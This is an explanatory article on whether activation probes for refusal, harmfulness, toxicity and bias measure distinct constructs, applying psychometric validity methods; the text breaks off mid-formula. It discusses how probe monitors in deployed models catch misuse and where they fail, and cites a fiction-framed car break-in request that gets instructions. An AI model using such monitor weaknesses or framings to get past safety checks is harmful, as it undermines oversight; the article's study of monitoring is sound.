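# Do activation probes for refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias measure different things?

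## What do activation probes measure, and what are they named after?

An activation probe is a small classifier that gives a score for a concept, based on the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Developers use probes to watch for misuse of their models, and researchers use them to study what information a model holds internally. Common probes have names such as "refusal", "harmfulness", "toxicity" and "bias". Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether measures with different names measure different things, and the same question applies to probes.

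### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Suppose a user types "Tell me how to break into my neighbour's car." At every layer, the model computes one long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in this sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the main series of activations (the "residual stream") as a running sum, in which each layer adds its own output to the vector from the layer below. Part of that output comes from attention, a mechanism that moves information between tokens. The activation at "car" in a middle layer can therefore also carry information about "break into" and "neighbour's".

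Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the read position, the token at which a researcher takes the activation, matters. One common read position is the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole request. Another is the last token of the marker that usually follows the request and opens the assistant's turn. No reply exists yet at either position, so a refusal probe applied there predicts whether the model will refuse.

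Most of the probes in this field are linear. Write h for the activation. A probe trained by logistic regression computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high on examples with the label and low on examples without it. The vector w is the probe's direction.

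The other common recipe, the difference of means, needs no fitting at all:

r = (average h over examples with the concept) − (average h over the baseline set)

score = h · r

The baseline set contains the examples without the concept. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If harmful requests average (3, 2) and harmless ones average (2, 1), then r = (1, 1). If the activation for the car request is (4, 2), its score is 4 + 2 = 6.

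A direction can also serve to change the model. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation during generation:

h′ = h + αr

With α = −2, the car request moves from (4, 2) to (2, 0) and its score drops to 2. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − ((h · r)/(r · r)) r

In this example, that gives (1, −1), which has a score of 0. The later layers then process the altered vector, and the experimenter checks whether the reply changes.

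Two other measures, cosine similarity and AUROC, recur in the literature. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors using the formula cos(u, v) = (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, and about 0.71 for (1, 1) and (1, 0). AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to forecast unsafe replies from the last token of the prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on a Llama model, meaning that a prompt that led to an unsafe reply scored higher than one that led to a safe reply about 98% of the time.

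### Why developers want these scores

Safety training teaches a model to decline the car request, but a clever rewording may still get an answer, so developers add monitors that check the traffic separately. Using a second language model to read everything the first one reads could double the running cost if the two are about equally capable, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. The paper's best probes for spotting cyberattack requests performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini. If a probe's score passes a set threshold, the system can step in before the model continues its reply.

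Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, scored every token as the conversation unfolded, using a probe that was a small network with a memory of earlier tokens. They compared it with a language model reading the text, setting both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful stretches in test conversations, while the language model caught 72.7%. The probe ran on one additional graphics processor and reduced the system's output by 0.6%.

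The score in this kind of monitor should rise as the user types the car request, then fall if the model refuses, since a refusal does no harm. Alfano and colleagues note that earlier work often gave a whole turn or conversation a single label. Such labels make it hard to tell whether a probe separates a harmful request from the harmless reply that follows.

### Where the names come from

A probe is named after the labels on its training examples, and the formulas above contain no term for harm or refusal. Any attribute that correlates with those labels can help the probe score well, and in safety data many attributes do.

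Models refuse most harmful requests, so sorting requests by harmfulness or by refusal can produce similar groups. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes the field's best-known direction, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, as the difference of means between *harmful* and *harmless* instructions. Barez and colleagues describe the same kind of direction as the difference between prompts that the model refuses and matched prompts with which it complies. If a model refuses every harmful request in the data and answers every harmless one, the two definitions use the same examples and yield the same vector. The data would then give no reason to call it a refusal direction rather than a harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues could cite the fact that ablating the direction removes refusal, but this shows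 the effect of an intervention, not what the score tracks when nobody intervenes.

Cases where the labels differ are more informative. Li and colleagues describe one where a user asked a Llama model for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. A probe trained on whether requests are harmful scored the exchange 0.998, while a probe trained on whether the reply would be unsafe scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct for their own labels, but a developer who treated either as a general "safety score" would have misread it.

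Wording also correlates with the labels. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes much of the agreement between monitors and refusals to explicit language, which raises the chance of both an alarm and a refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* cites Karne (2026) for the finding that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

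Toxicity labels are also correlated with mentions of social groups. Civil Comments is a collection of about 1.8 million online comments that has long been used to train toxicity classifiers. According to figures in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), about 8% of the comments count as toxic, but the share is about 20% among those that mention Black people, 19% for gay or lesbian people and 15% for Muslims. A classifier can lower its error on such data by treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Perspective, a comment-scoring service built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, seems to have done something like this. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, against 3% for the same sentence with "a French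 man". In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the model-written texts that Perspective flagged and in 0.7% of all the texts. These are older text classifiers, not probes, but a probe trained on the same labels could lower its error in the same way.

### What the four words refer to

The four concepts are easier to keep apart once it is clear what each is a property of.

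*Refusal* is a property of the model's reply, and means that the model declines to do what the user asked. Researchers often detect it crudely. For example, in one of their comparisons, Li and colleagues searched replies for 16 stock patterns of words.

Most *harmfulness* probes are meant to measure a property of the user's request, namely whether carrying it out would help to hurt someone. This property doesn't depend on the model's reply. Which requests count as harmful depends on a policy that somebody has to write. Alfano and colleagues, for example, treat techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when their purpose is harmful. They also apply the word to the model's own actions, which is a different property from the harmfulness of a request.

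*Toxicity* is a property of a piece of text, regardless of who wrote it. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) instead argues that words shouldn't be scored in isolation, because the harm depends on the situation in which someone uses them.

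*Social bias* is a pattern across groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines it as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that stem from historical and structural inequalities of power. A single polite reply can hardly establish it, so an evaluator has to compare replies, for example by sending the same request with different names in it.

The invented cases below show that each of the four can occur alone. In the first three, the model would have replied the same way whatever group the user belonged to.

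| What happens | Harmful request | Refusal | Toxic text | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user presents the car break-in as a scene for a novel, and the model gives working instructions | yes | no | no | no |
| The user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), and the model declines | no | yes | no | no |
| The user writes "Shut up, you idiot, and tell me when the library closes", and the model gives the hours | no | no | yes | no |
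| Over hundreds of courteous reference letters, the model calls men "brilliant" and equally qualified women "helpful" | no | no | no | yes |

The distinction between toxicity and bias is the least clear of these. The 2023 survey counts derogatory language and toxicity as forms of bias, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists slurs and hate speech as types of bias. Under these definitions, a racist insult is a positive example of both concepts, so better data collection will not remove the overlap. The library and reference-letter cases each still belong to only one concept.

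### Three senses of "distinct"

The claim that harmfulness and refusal are distinct can mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

They may mean that the concepts differ in meaning. Definitions and cases like those in the table are enough to settle this, without an experiment on a model.

They may mean that the model represents the concepts differently. This is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between models. A model trained only on examples where harmful requests were refused and harmless ones answered might well have a single direction for harmfulness and refusal, even if the difference is clear to a human reader. Two scores would be evidence of separate representation if each followed its own label where the labels disagree, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) report for harmfulness and refusal. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution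 that a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Or they may mean that one can change one representation without affecting the other behaviour. Separate directions do not guarantee this. Suppose that harmfulness and refusal lay along perpendicular directions in a middle layer, and that later layers computed whether to refuse partly from the harmfulness direction. Steering along harmfulness would then still change how often the model refuses. Barez and colleagues add another possible explanation for such an effect, which is that steering along one direction can disturb several features at once.

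### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists use the term *jingle* fallacy for assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and *jangle* fallacy for assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) traces the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples of both from personality questionnaires. Two scales called "orderliness" may cover quite different habits, one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". The item "I finish whatever I begin" can count towards "grit" on one questionnaire and "conscientiousness" on another.

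Language-model research has both problems. Perspective's definition of "toxicity" includes mere rudeness, while *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses the word for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. This is jingle, and probes trained on the two sets of labels could disagree without either being faulty. An example of jangle is that researchers have labelled effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" or "abusive", according to findings cited in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) warns that two papers measuring "bias" or "ideology" with embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to texts, may use one word for different mixtures of the target and irrelevant attributes. It calls this jangle, though by the usual definitions it is jingle. Of the 17 papers it reviewed, it credits only one with fully checking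 its measure against an independent instrument.

Both errors come in degrees. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends describing the evidence for them as weak, moderate or strong, and adopts the term "sibling constructs" for concepts that are closely related but not identical. Harmfulness and refusal are sibling constructs at least in meaning. Correlations between several measures of each concept are needed to show whether two *scores* with those names measure related things or the same thing. If a developer adds a "harmfulness" probe that in fact tracks refusal, it will mainly flag requests the model was going to decline anyway, and will miss the case where the novelist gets the instructions for the car.

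## How do psychologists test whether two measures are distinct?

No instrument measures the true harmfulness of a request, so a developer cannot validate a harmfulness probe by comparing its scores with the true values. Psychologists have the same problem with attributes such as anxiety, and many of their methods for this problem go back to two papers from the 1950s.

### Constructs

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argue that a test needs construct validation whenever nobody accepts any outside criterion as fully adequate. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating,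 but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail.

Further correlations help to decide what the test measures. In the example, the test also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition should correlate with class and vocational aims, so the near-zero correlations count against the idea that the test measures ambition. Psychologists now call the agreement with other anxiety measures convergent evidence, and the lack of correlation with measures of other things discriminant evidence.

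Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the criterion used to validate a test may be no better than the test itself. A psychiatrist's rating of "rigidity" is another fallible sample of the patient's behaviour. Similarly, the labels used to train a probe may be no better than the probe, whether they come from people or from another language model. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how warm things felt, and later trusted them more than their own sense of warmth because the readings were more consistent. A probe could likewise be better than its labels, but showing this would require evidence beyond those labels.

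### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A high correlation can also count against a test. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. The raters' general impression of each teacher had presumably influenced both ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959) generalised the point in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Every score reflects both a construct and the method used to measure it, so two scores can correlate because the constructs are related or because the method is the same. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two constructs with each of at least two methods and correlate every score with every other.

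In this invented example, a researcher measures three constructs for each of several hundred requests: the harmfulness of the request (H), the model's refusal (R) and the toxicity of the request's wording (T). The researcher measures each construct with both a probe on the model's activations and a text judge, a second language model that reads the conversation and rates it. The six scores correlate as follows.

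| | H probe | R probe | T probe | H judge | R judge | T judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H probe | – | | | | | |
| R probe | 0.75 | – | | | | |
| T probe | 0.70 | 0.65 | – | | | |
| H judge | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.40 | – | | |
| R judge | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.33 | 0.50 | – | |
| T judge | 0.42 | 0.35 | **0.55** | 0.45 | 0.40 | – |

The bold numbers show how well the two methods agree on the same construct. Campbell and Fiske first require these numbers to be well above zero, and all three are (0.60, 0.70 and 0.55). This requirement tests convergent validity, while the remaining comparisons test discriminant validity.

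Each bold number should also be higher than every correlation in its row and column between scores that differ in both construct and method. The largest of these correlations is 0.48, between the refusal probe and the harmfulness judge, so all three constructs pass. Published tests often failed this requirement, though Campbell and Fiske remark that it may seem too obvious to need stating.

They then check that each bold number is higher than the correlations between *different* constructs measured by the *same* method. The judges pass this test, but the probes all fail. For example, the harmfulness judge correlates at 0.60 with the harmfulness probe and at only 0.50 and 0.45 with the other judges. But the harmfulness probe correlates at 0.75 with the refusal probe and 0.70 with the toxicity probe. It correlates more strongly with probes for other constructs than with another measure of harmfulness,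 which indicates method variance.

Finally, the pairs of constructs should rank in the same order whichever methods the researcher uses. They do here, since H-R is always highest and R-T lowest. This suggests that the probes also pick up some real relations between the constructs.

The matrix can also be used to estimate the method variance roughly. The H-R correlation is 0.75 when both scores come from probes, and averages 0.465 when one comes from a probe and the other from a judge. If all the scores are about equally reliable, using probes for both adds nearly 0.29 to the correlation, while using judges for both adds less than 0.04. The matrix does not show what causes the effect in the probes, which might be anything from shared training prompts to explicit wording.

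Psychologists' tests have often done worse than these invented probes. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores for the same four traits on a word-association test correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske also discuss a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental test that had a similar format. They concluded that the data did not establish social intelligence as a separate dimension, which makes the test an example of the jangle fallacy.

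Passing all four comparisons would show only that the three constructs differ from each other. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but that a measure of poise should also differ from a measure of leadership. They suggest including some constructs that ought to be unrelated, such as whether a request is about cooking in the probe example. A sizeable correlation between the harmfulness and cooking probes would be hard to explain by the meaning of the two words.

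### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in a score lowers its correlation with everything else, so two noisy measures of one construct can look like measures of two. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A researcher could estimate a probe's reliability by retraining it on fresh examples and correlating the old and new scores on the same prompts. If the harmfulness and refusal probes both have a reliability of 0.90, correcting for unreliability raises their correlation from 0.75 to 0.75/0.90 = 0.83.

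The correction can also change the conclusion about method variance. If the harmfulness judge has a reliability of only 0.58, its correlation with the harmfulness probe rises from 0.60 to 0.60/√(0.90 × 0.58), which is also 0.83. The harmfulness probe then agrees with its own judge as closely as it does with the refusal probe. If the judge's reliability were 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.71, and the harmfulness probe would still agree more with the refusal probe. Campbell and Fiske warn that a noisy second method can make the first look more contaminated than it is. A comparison between probes and judges therefore needs the reliabilities of both.

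Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, say that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. They also point out that the correction formula assumes the errors in the two scores are independent. Probes trained on the same prompts may well break this assumption, because an odd batch of prompts could push both scores the same way. Part of the 0.83 correlation would then be shared error that the correction has magnified.

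### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

A popular shortcut reduces the comparison of two constructs to one number. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between measures of different constructs by the typical correlation between measures of the same construct. For harmfulness and refusal, the top of the fraction is

(0.75 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.48)/4 = 0.545

and the bottom is the geometric mean of the two bold numbers, √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.648. The ratio is 0.545/0.648 = 0.84. Researchers usually take a value above 0.85, or sometimes 0.90, as a sign that two measures are not distinct, so harmfulness and refusal just pass.

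Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is a corrected correlation of a kind that psychologists had used for decades, although its name suggests that it descends from Campbell and Fiske's matrix. In the example, the researcher can add each probe score to the matching judge score, with both on the same scale, and the two sums correlate at 0.66. Their reliabilities, calculated from the bold numbers, are 0.75 and 0.82. Correcting for these raises the correlation to 0.84, the same value as the ratio.

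The harmfulness probe thus fails Campbell and Fiske's same-method comparison, but harmfulness and refusal pass the ratio test. The results conflict because the ratio averages the 0.75 correlation between the two probes with three lower correlations that each involve a judge. The ratio therefore describes probes and judges combined, which is little help to a developer who plans to run only the probes.

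The ratio is also a poor guide to how closely the constructs themselves are related, though here it errs in the other direction. The 0.75 raises the numerator, and nothing in the denominator offsets it because both bold numbers are correlations between different methods. With only the cross-method correlations of 0.45 and 0.48 in the numerator, the ratio falls to 0.72.

The 0.85 limit is also arbitrary. Harmfulness and toxicity fail with a ratio of 0.86, although all four correlations between them are lower than those between harmfulness and refusal. Their ratio is higher only because the two toxicity measures agree less with each other than the two refusal measures do. Rönkkö and Cho prefer grades to a single limit, based on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation. They see no evidence of a problem below 0.8, a marginal problem from 0.8 to 0.9, a moderate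 one from 0.9 to 1, and a severe one at 1 or above.

### Separating the construct from the method

A factor model is more systematic than inspecting the correlation matrix. It treats each score as the sum of a part from the construct, a part from the method and a remainder specific to that score. The harmfulness probe would share its construct part with the harmfulness judge and its method part with the other probes. Fitting the model to all the correlations together gives an estimate of how strongly the constructs correlate with the method parts removed. The model also estimates how much of each score comes from the construct and how much from the method, which a researcher can only guess from the matrix.

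The invented matrix is too small for the full version of this model. Six scores give 15 correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: twelve strengths linking scores to constructs and methods, three correlations among the constructs and one between the methods. A third method would help a great deal, because nine scores give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns. With only two methods, the researcher has to make an assumption, such as that probes and judges share no method variance. On that assumption, harmfulness and refusal correlate at 0.72, the same as the cross-method ratio. If explicit wording raises both probe and judge scores, the assumption is false and 0.72 may be too high.

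More data does not always solve the problem. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the full model often fails to reach a solution or gives an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on simulated data built to suit it. They propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but using correlations free of measurement error and testing each comparison for statistical significance. The researcher estimates these correlations from several measures of each construct by each method. For probes, this could mean training several per concept on separate samples.

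### Can correlations show that an attribute exists?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this approach. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it *causes* variation in the scores. A table of correlations establishes neither condition, because something other than the attribute the researcher has in mind could raise several scores together and produce the same table.

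Rönkkö and Cho give examples showing that correlation alone doesn't establish whether two measures are distinct. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they are clearly different things. Two thermometers that measure the same temperature could correlate at only about 0.45 if one worked only above freezing and the other only below.

Cronbach and Meehl had answered an earlier version of the objection, from a psychologist who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. They replied that inferring an attribute from a pattern of correlations is ordinary inductive reasoning. It does not prove that anxiety exists, but it can rule out rival explanations one by one, as the lack of a correlation with social class helped to rule out ambition. This seems right. Even on Borsboom and colleagues' definition, if one attribute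 causes two scores, certain correlations should follow, and their absence is evidence against a shared cause. The requirement to show that the attribute causes the scores must still be met, but researchers who work with language models are better placed to do this than psychologists, since they can alter an activation and observe the result.

### What the tests found in AI benchmarks

Psychologists seldom run the full test. In three leading journals of organisational research, Rönkkö and Cho found 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity, only one of which used a multitrait-multimethod design. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. In 2026, AI researchers began applying these ideas on a large scale to benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

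Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They set aside eight that gave unreliable rankings or hardly separated the models, then checked how closely each pair of the remaining 48 agreed in ranking the models. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed well, but about as well across concepts as within them, so the data gave little reason to treat the abilities as separate. Among safety benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias, correlations within one concept were often near zero or negative. The researchers caution that this may be because the concepts have many sides, not because the benchmarks are bad.

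Method variance was large. On the bias benchmarks, a model's rank for gender bias predicted its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark better than its rank for gender bias on another benchmark. Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted a high correlation between two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer had a positive effect. A judge can therefore add strong method variance, unlike the judges in the invented matrix.

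BBQ is a bias benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John both go to the gym and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

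The clearest separation was between refusal, which these benchmarks test with harmful requests, and over-refusal, the rejection of harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also predicted each model's individual answers, using either one trait for a pair of benchmarks or a separate trait for each. Separate traits improved the AUROC by 0.062 for pairs with one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

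In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusal of harmful requests is a single attribute even within one benchmark. They started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three, the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and usable results for 81 models on 398 items. Its items include direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

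Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. They measured error with log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The best model with a single refusal ability had a log-loss of 0.322, while one with a separate ability for each type of item had 0.258. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the ability for copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it, rather than on a judgement that the request is harmful.

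Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). A correlation of 0.785 is also close to 0.8, where Rönkkö and Cho begin to see a problem, and they grade by the upper end of the confidence interval, which would be higher. So the evidence that HarmBench mixes copyright with something else is much stronger than the evidence that direct and contextual refusal are separate.

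Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If the items measured only one refusal ability, models with equal ability should pass each item equally often, whoever built them. When the researchers matched OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 on a single ability score, pass rates differed on 13 items. When they matched the models on ability for the relevant type of item, pass rates differed on only one. The single score may have created most of the apparent differences by mixing types of request, but the researchers note that the finer matching could also have hidden real differences.

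### What to decide before using the method on activations

These benchmark studies correlate scores across *models*, as psychologists correlate scores across people. A developer who wants to know whether two probes in one model measure different things needs correlations across *prompts*, which can give a different answer. If better safety training improves how models handle both harmful and toxic requests, the two abilities may correlate strongly across models, even if harmfulness and toxicity scores often diverge on individual prompts within each model. Model size can also drive correlations across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main "ability" that ordinary factor models extract from benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size.

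Correlations over prompts depend heavily on which prompts the researcher chooses. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of a study of hair colour and gender that samples only blond men and dark-haired women. No analysis of that sample could separate the two attributes. A set of prompts has the same problem if the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. The researcher also needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, with enough of each to tell refusal from harmfulness.

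The researcher also has to decide what counts as a separate method. Campbell and Fiske treat this as a matter of degree, with agreement between very similar methods being evidence of reliability and agreement between very different ones being evidence of validity. Two logistic-regression probes trained on random halves of one dataset are so alike that their agreement shows only reliability. A logistic-regression probe and a difference-of-means direction differ slightly more, but if they use the same activations and labels, they can share most of their errors. A text judge is a better second method because it does not use the activations, but it loses much of that advantage if the probe was trained on the judge's ratings as labels. For refusal, the researcher can also let the model reply and have people record whether it declined.

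The line between construct and method depends on the purpose. If a harmfulness probe partly tracks whether the model is about to refuse, that part of the score is contamination for a developer who wants to catch misuse but useful to one who wants to predict refusals. Campbell and Fiske made the same point by rearranging the social intelligence data, treating formats such as vocabulary and comprehension as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. With a similar swap in the invented matrix, the correlations of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 among the probes become evidence of some attribute that all three track, which the researcher then has to identify.

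## What can make two probe directions look alike?

The multitrait-multimethod matrix compares probes by correlating their scores. Papers on activations often report the cosine similarity of two directions instead, which doesn't require scoring any prompts. The two numbers measure different things and can even have opposite signs. The way a researcher builds the directions can also make their cosine similarity high or low, regardless of the concepts.

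### Angles and correlations

Take two linear probes with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, which give a prompt with activation h the scores w₁ · h and w₂ · h. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of prompts. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of h, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries, so the covariance of the two scores is the sum of w₁ᵢ w₂ⱼ Σᵢⱼ over every i and j, which matrix notation shortens to w₁ᵀΣw₂. By the same reasoning, the scores have variances w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂. Their correlation is therefore

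corr = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Removing Σ from this formula gives the cosine. The two agree for every pair of directions only if activations vary equally in all directions.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores correlate at 0.8, because the scores have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a variance of 10. Both scores mostly reflect the first entry, which varies more. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, but their scores are uncorrelated, with a covariance of 9 − 9 = 0.

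A developer who wants to know whether two monitors will flag the same traffic needs the correlation between their scores, which depends on the prompts as well as the probes. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and the averages of the two halves differ by about 5.7 on the first entry. That difference alone contributes a variance of 8. If the entry has a variance of 1 within each half, its total variance is again 9. The scores along (1, 1) and (1, −1) then correlate at 0.8 over all the prompts, entirely because of the difference between the halves. Within each half, the correlation is 0.

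### Choosing a geometry

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, this means dividing the first entry by 3. A probe's weight on that entry must then triple to give the same scores. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. In general, the cosine between two probes' weights after whitening equals the correlation between their scores.

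Unlike probe weights, a difference of means shrinks along with the activations, because it is a displacement from one average activation to another. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) were differences of means, whitening would turn them into (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), with a cosine of −0.8. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers routinely treat probe weights and differences of means as the same kind of object because both are lists of numbers of the same length. A cosine between probe weights and a difference of means is meaningful only after the researcher has chosen a geometry.

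Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not determine the coordinates in which cosines are measured. After its final layer, a language model computes the probability of each next word from the product of the activation and a vector for that word. If someone multiplied all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by the matching inverse, every probability would stay the same but the cosines would change. Two models that behave identically could therefore give different cosines for the same two concepts.

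Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. English versus French and male versus female are such concepts, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They show that, under some assumptions, this product can be computed as uᵀC⁻¹v instead of the ordinary u · v, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening u and v with C and then taking their ordinary product. For 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model, most pairs were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different pairs of languages, were less so. The paper does not cover intermediate layers, which many safety probes use.

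Near-perpendicular results under this product are weak evidence that concepts are distinct. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same transformation to words for emotions and found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. They got similar results with random categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with word vectors from an untrained model. The product is also awkward for tests of discriminant validity because it assumes that concepts can vary freely, and whether harmfulness and refusal can do so inside the model is in dispute.

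Whitening can still help because it gives low-variance directions more weight, and concept directions tended to avoid the directions of greatest variance in all 17 models in *Concepts Whisper* (2026). Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitening to remove similarity that arises only because activations are concentrated in some directions. They compared a direction for correct reasoning with one for refusal in two Qwen2.5 models. The whitened cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards in one model and layer 4 in the other, and averaged about 0.13 in magnitude. The safest course is to report the ordinary cosine, the whitened cosine and the correlation of the scores, since a conclusion that holds under only one of them depends on which geometry is used.

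### A shared baseline

Average activations tend to point in similar directions because all activations share an offset from zero. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters in a small language model was 0.362, and subtracting the overall mean reduced it to 0.002. A difference of means removes any offset common to all the prompts, but not one that the concept sets share and the baseline set lacks.

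Suppose a researcher subtracts the same baseline average from the averages for harmful and for toxic text:

r_A = c + a  and  r_B = c + b

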